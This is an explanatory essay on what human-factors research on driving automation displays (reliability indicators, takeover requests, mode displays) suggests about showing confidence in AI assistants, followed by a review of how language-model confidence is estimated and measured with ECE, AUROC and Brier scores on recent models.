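# What driving automation displays teach about showing confidence in AI assistants

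## Background: displays in automated cars and confidence in AI assistants

Driving automation is hardware and software that continuously does part or all of the driving, unlike automatic emergency braking, which acts only briefly. Displays and warnings in cars with driving automation show drivers what the system is doing, how well it is likely to cope, and when they must take over. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested many of these displays on drivers, mostly in simulators.

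An AI chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own, and its wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones. An AI agent is an assistant that also acts for its user, such as by editing files, running programs or sending messages. Users of both have to decide how far to rely on a machine that is often right but not always, as do drivers of partly automated cars, so the research on cars is an obvious place to look for advice on showing uncertainty. How much of that research applies to assistants depends on why the displays work in cars, when they do. The explanation starts with the job the automation leaves to the driver.

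### What the automation leaves to the driver

SAE International, an association of engineers, sets out the standard vocabulary in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It distinguishes six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, not the whole car, so one car may run at Level 2 on one stretch of road and at Level 3 on the next.

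At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and the system. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, says that the person at the wheel is driving even with feet off the pedals and without steering, and must supervise constantly. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving such systems, also leaves all responsibility with the driver, and it requires the system to monitor the driver. Above 10 km/h, the system must prompt drivers to look at the road once they have looked away for five seconds. It must prompt them to put their hands on the wheel after five seconds with hands off, or up to ten if their eyes stay on the road. The regulation notes that the monitoring equipment detects physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the task.

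At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver no longer has to monitor the road or the system, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, but must remain available to resume driving. When the system meets something it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request, which the standard calls a "request to intervene". Under the standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (distributed by iTeh), the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. In one of the standard's examples, a radar sensor fails, and the car slows down and keeps driving for those seconds while the driver gets ready. In another, a feature that drives through motorway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene, and the driver takes over to steer around it.

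Drivers do not necessarily know which of these jobs they have. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE levels and found that the taxonomy is clearer than these groups' understanding of it. The standard also assigns roles according to how the system is designed, not how the person behaves, so someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, though a negligent one. Much of a display's job is to get people back to doing what their role requires.

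### Three kinds of message

A reliability indicator shows, moment by moment, how well the automation should cope. Kunze (2019) argues in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* that drivers need one because they cannot memorise a system's operating limits, especially limits that its developers may not know. Fog, for example, can make the automation less reliable because its droplets scatter the pulses of the car's laser sensors. In a simulator experiment, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency* (2019), displayed reliability as a heartbeat animation in the instrument panel, with a number beside it. The animation beat 50 times a minute when visibility exceeded about 1,000 metres, and the rate rose as the fog thickened, reaching 140 when visibility fell below about 90 metres. Earlier experimenters had used an uncertain-looking face and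 a row of seven bars.

The counterpart in an AI assistant is a confidence display, which is any number, colour or phrase that shows how likely the output is to be right. Examples include "80% sure" beside an answer, an amber line under a doubtful sentence, or a remark that a date may be wrong. How a model estimates its confidence is a separate question from how a user interprets the display.

A takeover request is more abrupt. In the heartbeat experiment, it came as a visual signal and a sound seven seconds before a collision. UN Regulation No. 157, UNECE's rules for automated lane keeping systems, also requires any on-board screen that the driver is using for something else to shut off as soon as the request comes. An AI agent's request for attention serves the same purpose when the agent is stuck, lacks information or needs permission. But a request for permission before an action, known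 as an approval prompt, may be closer to the driver-confirmed manoeuvres in Regulation 171 than to a takeover request. In these manoeuvres, the system displays a proposed lane change, gives the driver enough time to respond, and does nothing without confirmation. An unanswered takeover request can end with the car stopping in its lane, whereas an unanswered proposal or approval prompt ordinarily leaves things as they were.

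The remaining message is the mode, or which state the automation is in. Regulation 171 separates "off" from "active" and from two forms of stand-by, one in which the system could start and one in which it is outside its limits. The car must show whether the system is active or on stand-by, and this indicator must be impossible to confuse with that of a more capable automated driving system in the same vehicle, because a driver who believes that Level 3 is on when only Level 2 is on will look away. Mode awareness means knowing the current state, what the automation will do in it, and what remains for the user to do. An assistant can support it by showing whether it is answering with or without a web search, drafting an email or sending it, and still working or waiting for a reply.

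Regulation 171 also lists the information the car must give the driver: the status of the system, current and intended manoeuvres, any action the driver needs to take, failures, and system boundaries that the car has reached or is approaching. The list does not include a graded reading of reliability, which is the car message most like a confidence display in an AI assistant. The closest item is the warning of an upcoming boundary, which is a yes-or-no signal. The case for showing graded reliability therefore rests on experiments instead of regulatory practice.

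All three messages support situation awareness. Kunze and colleagues use the engineer Mica Endsley's model of it, in which a person perceives what is going on, understands it, and projects what will happen next. A driver sees brake lights, understands that a queue has formed, and foresees that the car will have to stop. Someone supervising an agent might notice that it has opened a file, but that would be of little use unless they also understood that the file is the live customer database and foresaw that the next step will overwrite it.

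### Trust, reliance and two meanings of calibration

A driver may understand every message and still do the wrong thing, and research distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later work on cars and AI cites, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance covers accepting, checking, overriding or ignoring the system. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a user who doubts an AI assistant's answer may still paste it into a report because the deadline is ten minutes away.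 Asking people only how much they trust a system therefore does not measure what they would do with it.

Misuse is relying on automation when it should not be trusted. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. Misuse remains a risk even when automation improves. According to Regulation 171, the better a driving system is, the more likely drivers are to assume that it always works and to relax their supervision. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies this framework to AI agents and uses the term "automation bias" for deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence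 is available.

"Calibration" means one thing to people who study trust and another to people who study language models. Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust and what the system can do. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe the ideal for automated driving as trust that corresponds exactly to the system's capabilities and actual performance, a state in which neither misuse nor disuse occurs. Statistical calibration is a property of the numbers and involves no user at all. A system has it if, for every stated confidence *p*,

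P(the answer is right | the stated confidence is *p*) = *p*,

so that about 70 of every 100 answers marked "70%" are right.

A confidence display can be perfectly calibrated in the statistical sense and still not help users find errors. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One display puts "80%" on every answer. Another puts "90%" on 80 answers, of which 72 are right, and "40%" on the other 20, of which 8 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but a user with time to check 20 answers would find 12 of the 20 errors by checking those marked "40%". With the first display, the user could only pick at random and would find 4 on average. The second display has better discrimination, meaning that it better separates right answers from wrong ones. Neither display determines how much the user trusts the assistant. A user may ignore even an excellent confidence number, or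 may know quite well from long experience when to believe an assistant that shows no number.

Lee and See break appropriate trust down into three properties, one of which is calibration. Trust can be poorly calibrated in two opposite ways, overtrust and distrust. A driver who treats a Level 2 system as if the car could drive itself is overtrusting, as is a user who accepts every legal citation from an assistant that sometimes invents them.

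Resolution is how finely trust follows changes in capability. If a driver trusts the automation almost as much in thick fog as in clear air, a large drop in capability has produced only a small drop in trust. Resolution is also poor when a user treats an answer marked "95%" and one marked "60%" almost alike. Kunze and colleagues gave their heartbeat display several levels because they knew of no earlier driving study that had tested whether a finer signal makes trust more appropriate.

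Specificity concerns what a person trusts a system to do. With high functional specificity, a driver trusts the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead but not to follow worn lane markings. Similarly, a user trusts an assistant to shorten a supplied text but not to recall page numbers from memory. Lee and See add temporal specificity, in which trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment instead of settling at a long-run average. A reliability indicator is mainly meant to support temporal specificity. One confidence figure for a whole answer may do little for functional specificity, because it does not show which part of the answer is weak.

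### Four conditions for a useful display

Taken together, these ideas give an argument for why a display of uncertainty should help in a car, and it rests on four conditions.

1. The signal tracks the chance of error.
2. The user can learn what the signal means.
3. The user notices the signal and can act in time.
4. Acting on it is worth the cost.

A display needs all of these qualities, since strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. An accurate number has no effect if nobody looks at it, and people soon learn to ignore a flashing light that is unrelated to errors.

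Kunze and colleagues distinguish attention that people direct by their own plans from attention that a striking stimulus draws. The more reliable the automation, the more reason people have to direct their attention elsewhere, and the less likely they are to be watching when it fails. Even a driver whose trust is exactly right can miss a failure this way, so some signals have to draw the eye. Drivers also need effort to act on a signal and to keep an eye on the display. In the heartbeat experiment, monitoring the display raised drivers' workload and interfered with their other task.

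In the same experiment, Kunze and colleagues arranged several of the conditions in advance. The 34 participants drove in a simulator where the displayed heart rate was designed to follow visibility. Those with the display received an explanation of it, and everyone practised in the simulator for 30 to 40 minutes. The screen turned red for half a second whenever the heart rate rose. The safer takeovers they report are evidence that a display can help when its designers have ensured that the signal is reliable and that users understand it and notice when it changes. The experiment doesn't show that an assistant's confidence display meets the same conditions in ordinary use. The argument carries over from cars to assistants only where all four conditions hold.

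Automated cars and AI assistants may differ in feedback, urgency and users' goals. A driver can see the car drift towards the verge, but a user may never discover that a date in an assistant's answer was wrong. Users who do not find out which answers were wrong have little from which to learn what the confidence signal means. Drivers may have a milder version of this problem if their automation seldom fails. Urgency may differ because a takeover request allows seconds, whereas many of an agent's requests could wait for an hour, which gives the user more time to act and less reason to look up. Goals may also vary more among assistant users. Drivers mostly want to arrive without a collision, but one person asks an assistant for a limerick and another for the dose of a medicine. Lee and See define trust in relation to a person's goals, so by their definition one user could reasonably accept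 an answer that another should check carefully, even if its stated confidence is the same.

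## Reliability indicators in cars and what they change

Showing an operator how sure the automation is from moment to moment has a precedent in aviation. Ice buildup can make an aircraft lose lift and stall. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network decision aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a simulator with a moving cockpit. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half received continual updates on its confidence in its ability to do the task.

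The pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Both groups had information about the aid's reliability, so the difference came from the updates. Pilots who knew only the overall figure were like a user who sees "80%" beside every answer. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is even less informative, because it includes no accuracy rate.

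Pilots need to know when an aid is likely to be wrong because a wrong aid can be worse than none. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports a related experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which described the icing problem, and nine had a command display, which recommended what to do about it. Either display helped when its information was accurate. When the information was inaccurate, pilots handled the icing worse than those without any aid, especially with command displays. An assistant that recommends an action, such as a change to a medicine, is more like a command display than a status display.

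McGuirl and Sarter's pilots also had a good chance to learn how useful the confidence information was. They flew with the aid 28 times and could soon tell from the aircraft's behavior whether they had responded well. Few of the driving experiments gave drivers a comparable chance.

### A face, an alarm and seven bars

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver Automation Interaction*, showed drivers a schematic face with an uncertain expression in the instrument panel when the situation was unclear. Kunze and colleagues, who built on this experiment, report that the face increased the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or course. The face was either present or absent, so it could indicate uncertainty but not how much.

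A face that appears only in unclear situations is similar to an alarm, which raises the question of whether information about uncertainty gives drivers anything that an ordinary alarm would not. *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles* (Heesen and Baumann, 2013) compared uncertainty information with conventional alarms in a simulator with 50 participants. Drivers who received uncertainty information during the drive understood the system more accurately than drivers with alarms, and their trust was better adjusted. A plausible reason is that drivers learn about the system from an alarm only when it goes off, whereas a continuous signal lets them notice, even during uneventful driving, which situations are hard for the automation.

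In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 drivers ride through snow in a simulator. For one group, a row of seven bars in the instrument panel, one per level, showed the system's uncertainty. Drivers with the bars spent more time looking away from the road and working on other tasks than drivers without them, but they took over the driving faster when they had to.

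Anyone designing a confidence display for an assistant would most like to reproduce this result, in which users supervise less and still respond better when it matters. Six years later, Kunze and colleagues found a different pattern. They measured far more, so their experiment shows more clearly where the benefits and drawbacks arise.

### The heartbeat experiment, step by step

Closely related experiments had put each driver through several takeovers. Kunze and colleagues thought this unrepresentative of real systems, so they let the automation fail only once. After a practice session, their 34 participants rode for 20 minutes along a simulated British motorway at 70 mph, while the car changed lanes and overtook by itself. The fog had four levels, about 300 metres of visibility apart, and the heartbeat display showed 50, 80, 110 or 140 beats per minute depending on the level. During the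 ride, participants searched for targets among distracting shapes on a tablet fixed to the centre console, which kept their eyes off the road much as a film or an email would.

At several points, the experimenter asked drivers to rate, as a percentage, how much they trusted the system to drive safely. Midway through, the simulation froze without warning, the screens went blank, and drivers answered four questions about the traffic around them.

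The air was clear for 40 seconds, with the display at its minimum, and then the fog was at its thickest for 40 seconds, with the display at its maximum. At the end, the automation failed and issued a takeover request, with a stopped vehicle ahead and another car passing on the right. A driver who noticed only the stopped vehicle might swerve into the passing car.

Only drivers who had the display adjusted their trust to the fog. In Kunze and colleagues' statistical model, each step towards clearer air raised trust by about 16 percentage points in that group and by less than one point in the other. The display gave trust what Lee and See call resolution, meaning that trust varied with how capable the automation was.

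All the drivers could see the fog, but those without the display went on trusting the automation about as much as before. The display therefore added little raw information. Its contribution was to show that fog makes the automation less reliable, which drivers may not have known. The explanation that came with the display may account for some of the difference, because the experiment compared drivers who had both with drivers who had neither. A third group with only the explanation would have separated their effects.

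Another, simpler reason to be careful with the trust ratings is that people who have a number in front of them, and have just learned that a high number is bad, may give a lower percentage when an experimenter asks for one, whether or not their attitude has changed. But their behaviour changed too. With the display, drivers solved fewer search tasks as visibility fell. Eye tracking showed that, between the clear 40 seconds and the foggy 40 seconds, the share of their viewing time spent on the road rose by about 22 percentage points and the share spent on the tablet fell by about as much. The control group's attention did not change significantly.

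The evidence on situation awareness is weaker. Drivers with the display did better on all four questions, answering 68% correctly overall, compared with 49% for drivers without it. The gap was 29 percentage points on two of the questions but only six on another, which is a difference of one person in groups of this size. The significance test (p = .037) treats all 136 answers as independent, although each driver gave four of them. The size of the effect is very uncertain, though its direction is consistent across the questions.

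For the takeover and the drivers' own ratings, Kunze and colleagues report these averages:

| Measure | With display | Without display | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s | Yes (p = .032) |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² | Yes (p = .010) |
| Time from takeover request to first input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s | No |
| Effort, rated from 1 to 7 | 5.5 | 3.7 | Yes (p < .001) |
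| Frustration, rated from 1 to 7 | 3.3 | 3.2 | No |

The minimum time to collision is a driver's smallest safety margin during the manoeuvre. For a car still doing 70 mph, the two averages correspond to about 87 and 51 metres from the stopped vehicle. Drivers with the display also swerved less sharply. With so few participants, the estimate is imprecise. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds for the difference in time, so the display could have given drivers a lot of extra room or almost none.

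Faster reactions explain little of the advantage. If every car had held its speed from the request, seven seconds before a collision, until the driver's first input, drivers with the display would have had about 4.9 seconds left and those without it 4.6. By the closest moment of the manoeuvre, this 0.3-second gap had grown to 1.1 seconds. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come after drivers touched the controls, which fits the explanation that those with the display had been watching the road, already knew about the passing car and could choose a way out sooner.

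### What drivers paid for the display

The display helped drivers in one manoeuvre but took their attention throughout the drive. Drivers with the display solved fewer search tasks than the control group, even when its reading was at its lowest and they had nothing to act on. According to the fitted model, they made about ten more glances a minute at the road, the instruments and the display than the control group in the 40 seconds of clear weather, and about 23 more in thick fog. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their viewing time on the display. This left less time for the road as well as the tablet, and Kunze and colleagues point out that looking away from the road raises the risk of a crash.

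In interviews, participants particularly disliked having to watch the display constantly to notice changes. The red flash that accompanied each increase should have made this unnecessary, but it lasted only half a second and was easy to miss for someone absorbed in a tablet. The reminder that the system could fail did not upset participants. Frustration was almost the same in both groups, and watching the simulated heartbeat did not raise drivers' own heart rates.

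Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would keep monitoring a display this closely while the system performs safely. They cite a longitudinal simulator study by Large and colleagues (2017) in which prolonged monitoring of a visual uncertainty display led drivers to miss changes. Drivers who looked at the display less often would spend less effort on it but also benefit less, so an experiment that lasts one afternoon may overstate both the effort and the benefit over months of use.

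An assistant's confidence display would also take effort to use, but of a different kind. Users could see a number beside an answer without looking away from their task, but they would have to consider it for each answer, even though most answers are right.

### Did the display free attention or use it up?

Kunze's drivers looked at the road more when they had a reliability indicator, and Helldin's looked at it less. Both groups of researchers counted their result as a success, and both could be right, because a reliability indicator is meant to move attention to where it is needed, not simply to increase it.

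An invented example shows how one display could produce both patterns. Suppose drivers without a display look at the road 35% of the time in all conditions, while drivers with one look at it 20% of the time in good conditions and 60% in bad ones. If conditions are bad for a tenth of the drive, the display lowers the average to 24%, which fits the first experiment. If they are bad for half of the drive, it raises the average to 40%, which fits the second.

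This cannot be the whole explanation, because the drivers with the display in Kunze's study monitored more than the control group in clear air too. A difference in the side task may also matter. Kunze and colleagues told everyone to work on the search task whenever the automation was on, so the control group was already looking away a good deal, and the display could do little to increase that. Drivers who start out watching the road, as cautious people might in snow, have more room to look away once a row of bars indicates that all is well.

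The results on speed are easier to reconcile. Kunze and colleagues suggest that the side task kept both of their groups from growing drowsy, so everyone reacted quickly and there were no slow reactions for the display to correct. A quick reaction is also not necessarily a safe one. A driver who takes the wheel at once without having seen the passing car scores well on speed but badly on the remaining safety margin.

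Until a study tests both displays with the same drivers, weather and side task, the safest reading is that a reliability indicator can redistribute drivers' attention, but whether it reduces the total attention they need depends on how attentive they were before. This matters for assistants because a display would need to get users who accept nearly everything to check more, and users who check nearly everything to check less.

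### A signal that was right by design

All of these benefits depended on the display being right, and in the heartbeat experiment it could not be wrong. The simulator computed the displayed heart rate directly from the visibility. If *v* is the visibility in metres, then between the two ends of the scale

displayed heart rate = 140 − 90 × (*v* − 91) / (1,006 − 91).

A real car would have to estimate how well its sensors and software were working, and that estimate could be wrong. It would also have to combine many sources of uncertainty. Kunze and colleagues used only fog, to keep the experiment clean, and mention faint lane markings, dense traffic and other weather as conditions they left out.

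Even so, the formula is based on visibility. A reading of 110 means that one can see about 400 metres, not that the automation has a particular chance of failing, so the display can't be assessed for statistical calibration. Its timing was perfect, since the reading was at its maximum for the 40 seconds before the only failure. The experiment therefore measures what a correct signal can do, but not how much of the benefit would remain if the signal were sometimes wrong.

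*An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues, 2016) tested how drivers responded to a signal that was deliberately made unreliable. Thirty-four volunteers rode in a moving simulator that sometimes announced reduced confidence, meaning that the system was performing below its best but not badly enough to have to switch off. The car might then drift slowly out of its lane. The experimenters varied how well the notices matched the actual need to take over, whether the driver could see why the car was drifting, and what the consequences were.

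Tijerina and colleagues report that drivers were least likely to take over before a drift began when the notices were poorly matched to the need to take over and the cause was hard to see. Some of these drivers also responded later. Fewer drivers responded late when the notices matched the need perfectly. The researchers discuss this as a "cry wolf" effect, in which people discount a warning that has proved false before. Poor visibility of the cause worsens the effect, presumably because drivers who cannot check a notice against the road can judge it only by its track record. Users of AI assistants often have to judge by track record too.

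Drivers in the experiment judged the notices useful and acceptable in every condition, including those where the notices matched badly and some drivers reacted late. People can approve of a confidence signal that works badly, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that a display works.

Lee and Pitts, in *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, studied the same problem with 20 drivers in a simulator. When the displayed confidence matched the system's reliability, drivers made more correct decisions about taking over and trusted the system more. The sample is small, but the result agrees with Tijerina's and with the icing experiment, in which inaccurate advice left pilots worse off than no advice. When a reliability indicator is itself unreliable, drivers have to supervise it as well as the driving automation.

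### Quieter displays and finer detail

If much of the burden comes from having to look at the display, an obvious remedy is a display that drivers can take in without looking directly at it. Kunze developed one in his doctoral research and also did a preliminary evaluation of a seat that signals uncertainty through touch. He then tested the peripheral display against the heartbeat display in the simulator. Drivers glanced at their instruments less and reported less effort with the peripheral display, while their driving and trust ratings indicated that the benefits remained. Some of the glances and effort that the heartbeat display required were therefore due to its form, and drivers can get the information with less of both.

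Designers can also choose how finely to divide the information. In *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues displayed the uncertainty of several functions separately. In principle, this should help with specificity.

In the simulator, the benefit for takeovers was greatest among the least experienced drivers. Experienced drivers may already judge from the road which part of the task is difficult, though the experiment did not test this explanation directly. In interviews, participants described the added workload as a major obstacle to the benefit. More detail gives drivers more to act on but also more to read, just when they most need to watch the road. Showing confidence in a language model's answer involves a similar choice between one figure for the whole answer and separate figures for its parts, although readers usually have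 more time than drivers.

In the same publication, Kunze and colleagues looked for signals that are easier to read. They compared 11 visual properties that could convey uncertainty in an augmented-reality display, which overlays graphics on the driver's view of the road. Hue and animation worked best for conveying changes. Kunze adds in his thesis that participants in a sorting task also put these signals in a consistent order from low to high uncertainty. Without that consistency, half of the users might take a stronger pulse to mean greater confidence, and the display would mislead them even when the underlying estimate was perfect.

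*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) describes three designs for a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's forward view. Each design puts the driver's side task on the display and also shows the automation's uncertainty there, to draw the driver's gaze back to the road. The designs target perception, the first of Endsley's levels of situation awareness, and are based on the view that anyone who may have to take over in a safety-critical situation should stay "in the loop" and not simply wait for an alarm.

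Putting information in the driver's line of sight does not guarantee safer driving. In a thesis on human-automation interaction in automated driving, Dikmen used augmented-reality cues to show drivers what the car could sense. Drivers adjusted their trust better and viewed the displays positively, but the displays brought no major safety benefits. This is the clearest evidence to set against the heartbeat experiment. Better trust calibration should improve attention, and better attention should make takeovers safer, but either step can fail, and an experiment that measures only trust tests neither. Helldin's thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, raises a related worry about decision support in general, that automation meant to lighten people's work may demand more involvement and expertise from them.

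### How far short simulator drives can carry the argument

Participants in these experiments typically knew that the automation could fail, had recently learned how to respond, and experienced a failure within an hour, whereas owners of real cars go months without one. In the heartbeat experiment, all participants heard that the system was fallible and practised several emergency manoeuvres before the 20-minute drive. Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that even one failure in that time is more than a realistic system would produce, and they cite earlier research in which people detected a smaller proportion of failures when failures were rarer.

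Rare failures also change how drivers experience a correct signal. Suppose that a car's automation fails once in 1,000 hours, always in thick fog, and that thick fog makes up 50 of those hours. A display that reaches its maximum in thick fog works well, because it marks out only 5% of the driving time and catches every failure. But the driver will see about 49 hours of maximum readings without a failure for each hour with one. In the experiment, the failure followed after 40 seconds. Drivers in the real car could come to treat an accurate signal as uninformative, and respond to it much as Tijerina's drivers responded to notices that did not match.

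Rare failures make a display more valuable to drivers who still look at it, because drivers who have not seen the automation fail are the least ready for a failure. The simulator studies do not settle whether this benefit outweighs the effect of drivers no longer looking, and experiments would have to run for a very long time to do so. Even the three days over which Jansen and colleagues (2025) studied 50 participants are short compared with the years that people keep a car, or the thousands of questions that a regular user may ask an assistant.

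The evidence shows fairly clearly that when a signal rises before trouble and drivers know what it means, they shift their attention to the road in time. In the heartbeat experiment, this gave them a wider margin in an emergency. McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots supports the same conclusion with a stricter comparison, more practice and a more direct measure of harm. The evidence is much weaker for a display that is only roughly accurate, that nobody explains and that people see every day for a year, and most assistants would have to show their confidence under those conditions.

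## Whether a displayed confidence is right and whether users can find out

In Kunze's simulator, the fog display took its reading directly from the visibility, so it could not be wrong. An AI assistant has no direct measure of whether an answer is right, so its developers must estimate the chance from what the language model produces. If the estimate is poor, users can protect themselves only if they notice that it is.

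### Where the number comes from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Token probabilities take no extra computation to produce, but they measure how likely the model is to write a particular string of words, not how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a model is asked for the year of an event and has a probability of 0.5 of writing "1912", 0.3 of writing "In 1912" and 0.2 of writing "1911". The most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, but the two strings that give the year as 1912 have a combined probability of 0.8. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often withhold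 token probabilities for their commercial models. It also cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training step that rewards answers people prefer, distorted these probabilities.

Another method is to ask the same question several times. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the answers can differ, and the share that agree serves as the confidence:

agreement = (samples that give the most common answer) / (all samples).

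If seven out of ten runs give the year 1912, the confidence is 70%, even if the wording around the year differs. A program has to recognise when two answers mean the same thing, which is easy for a year and hard for a page of advice. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, so it misses any mistake that the model makes every time. Each sample also requires another full run, and Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* that this takes especially large amounts of computation for models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

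The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a closed commercial model is to ask it for a number in the prompt, a method called verbalized confidence. This works through any text interface. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of the answer, and the number may reflect how people write about being sure, or how the prompt worded the question, more than the chance that the answer is wrong.

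Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, measured how much a model's stated confidence depends on the wording of the request for it. They took answers that DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had given to 99 trivia questions and, without changing the answers, asked each model how likely they were to be right. Then they asked again, once with a paraphrase and once for the probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from one. Scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. If an assistant coloured every answer below 0.8 amber, a developer who reworded an instruction that the user never sees would change the colour of up to 9% of answers.

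### Calibration error and discrimination

To measure statistical calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|.

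Here n_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and N is the total. An ECE of 0.10 means the stated confidence is off by ten percentage points on average. The result depends somewhat on how many bins the researcher chooses.

Discrimination needs a different measure. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

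AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong).

A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. (The curve in the name plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves.)

The assistant that puts "80%" on each of 100 answers, 80 of them right, has an ECE of |0.8 − 0.8| = 0. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the general case, and *CALIBER* (2026) gives it as the reason to report both measures. The assistant that marked 80 answers "90%" and 20 answers "40%" also has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.75. Conversely, a display that puts "60%" on all 80 right answers and "50%" on all 20 wrong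 ones has a perfect AUROC of 1 but a poor ECE of 0.42.

Miscalibration is much the easier of the two faults to repair. A developer who finds that answers marked 90% are right 70% of the time can relabel them "70%", but relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones with the same score. In one set of tests, a method proposed in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) cut the ECE of Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.076 to 0.017 but raised the AUROC only from 0.809 to 0.822. The paper also warns that some correction methods reach an ECE near zero by giving all answers nearly the same score, which amounts to the "80% on everything" display.

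### Measurements on models from 2025 and 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and requested a probability with each answer. Some questions were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored the models with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing among four options and honestly reporting 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

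The Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration, so a better score doesn't always mean better calibration. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.16 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.05 if it is right 95% of the time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, but its score ties with that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. Claude Opus 4.6 was also underconfident on all four types of question. The gap between the best and worst models is much safer evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Flash-Lite, which come from the same company and generation, had scores that differed by more than a factor of three, so a user who has learned what "90%" means in one can't assume it means the same in the other.

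*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports expected calibration error (ECE) on exercises that required filling gaps in proofs. The ECE was 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.27 for Gemini 3, even though Gemini 3 was the second-best model at the exercises. Calibration at the top of the scale matters most for a display, because that is where users stop checking. At the highest confidence level, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Users could therefore rely on GPT-5.2's most confident answers much more than on Gemini 3.1's, although the two models had the same overall ECE.

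Calibration also shifts with the task. *Confidence Comes from Experience* reports verbalized confidence for the same models in three sets of tests:

| Tests | Gemini 3.5 Flash, ECE | Gemini 3.5 Flash, AUROC | Claude Sonnet 4.6, ECE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.076 | 0.809 | 0.025 | 0.851 |
| Second set | 0.222 | 0.659 | 0.059 | 0.696 |
| Third set | 0.159 | 0.748 | 0.075 | 0.670 |

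In the third set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has less than half the calibration error of Gemini 3.5 Flash, but its confidence is worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Sonnet's confidence is therefore better for a user who wants it to match accuracy on average, and Gemini's is better for a user who wants to know which answers to check.

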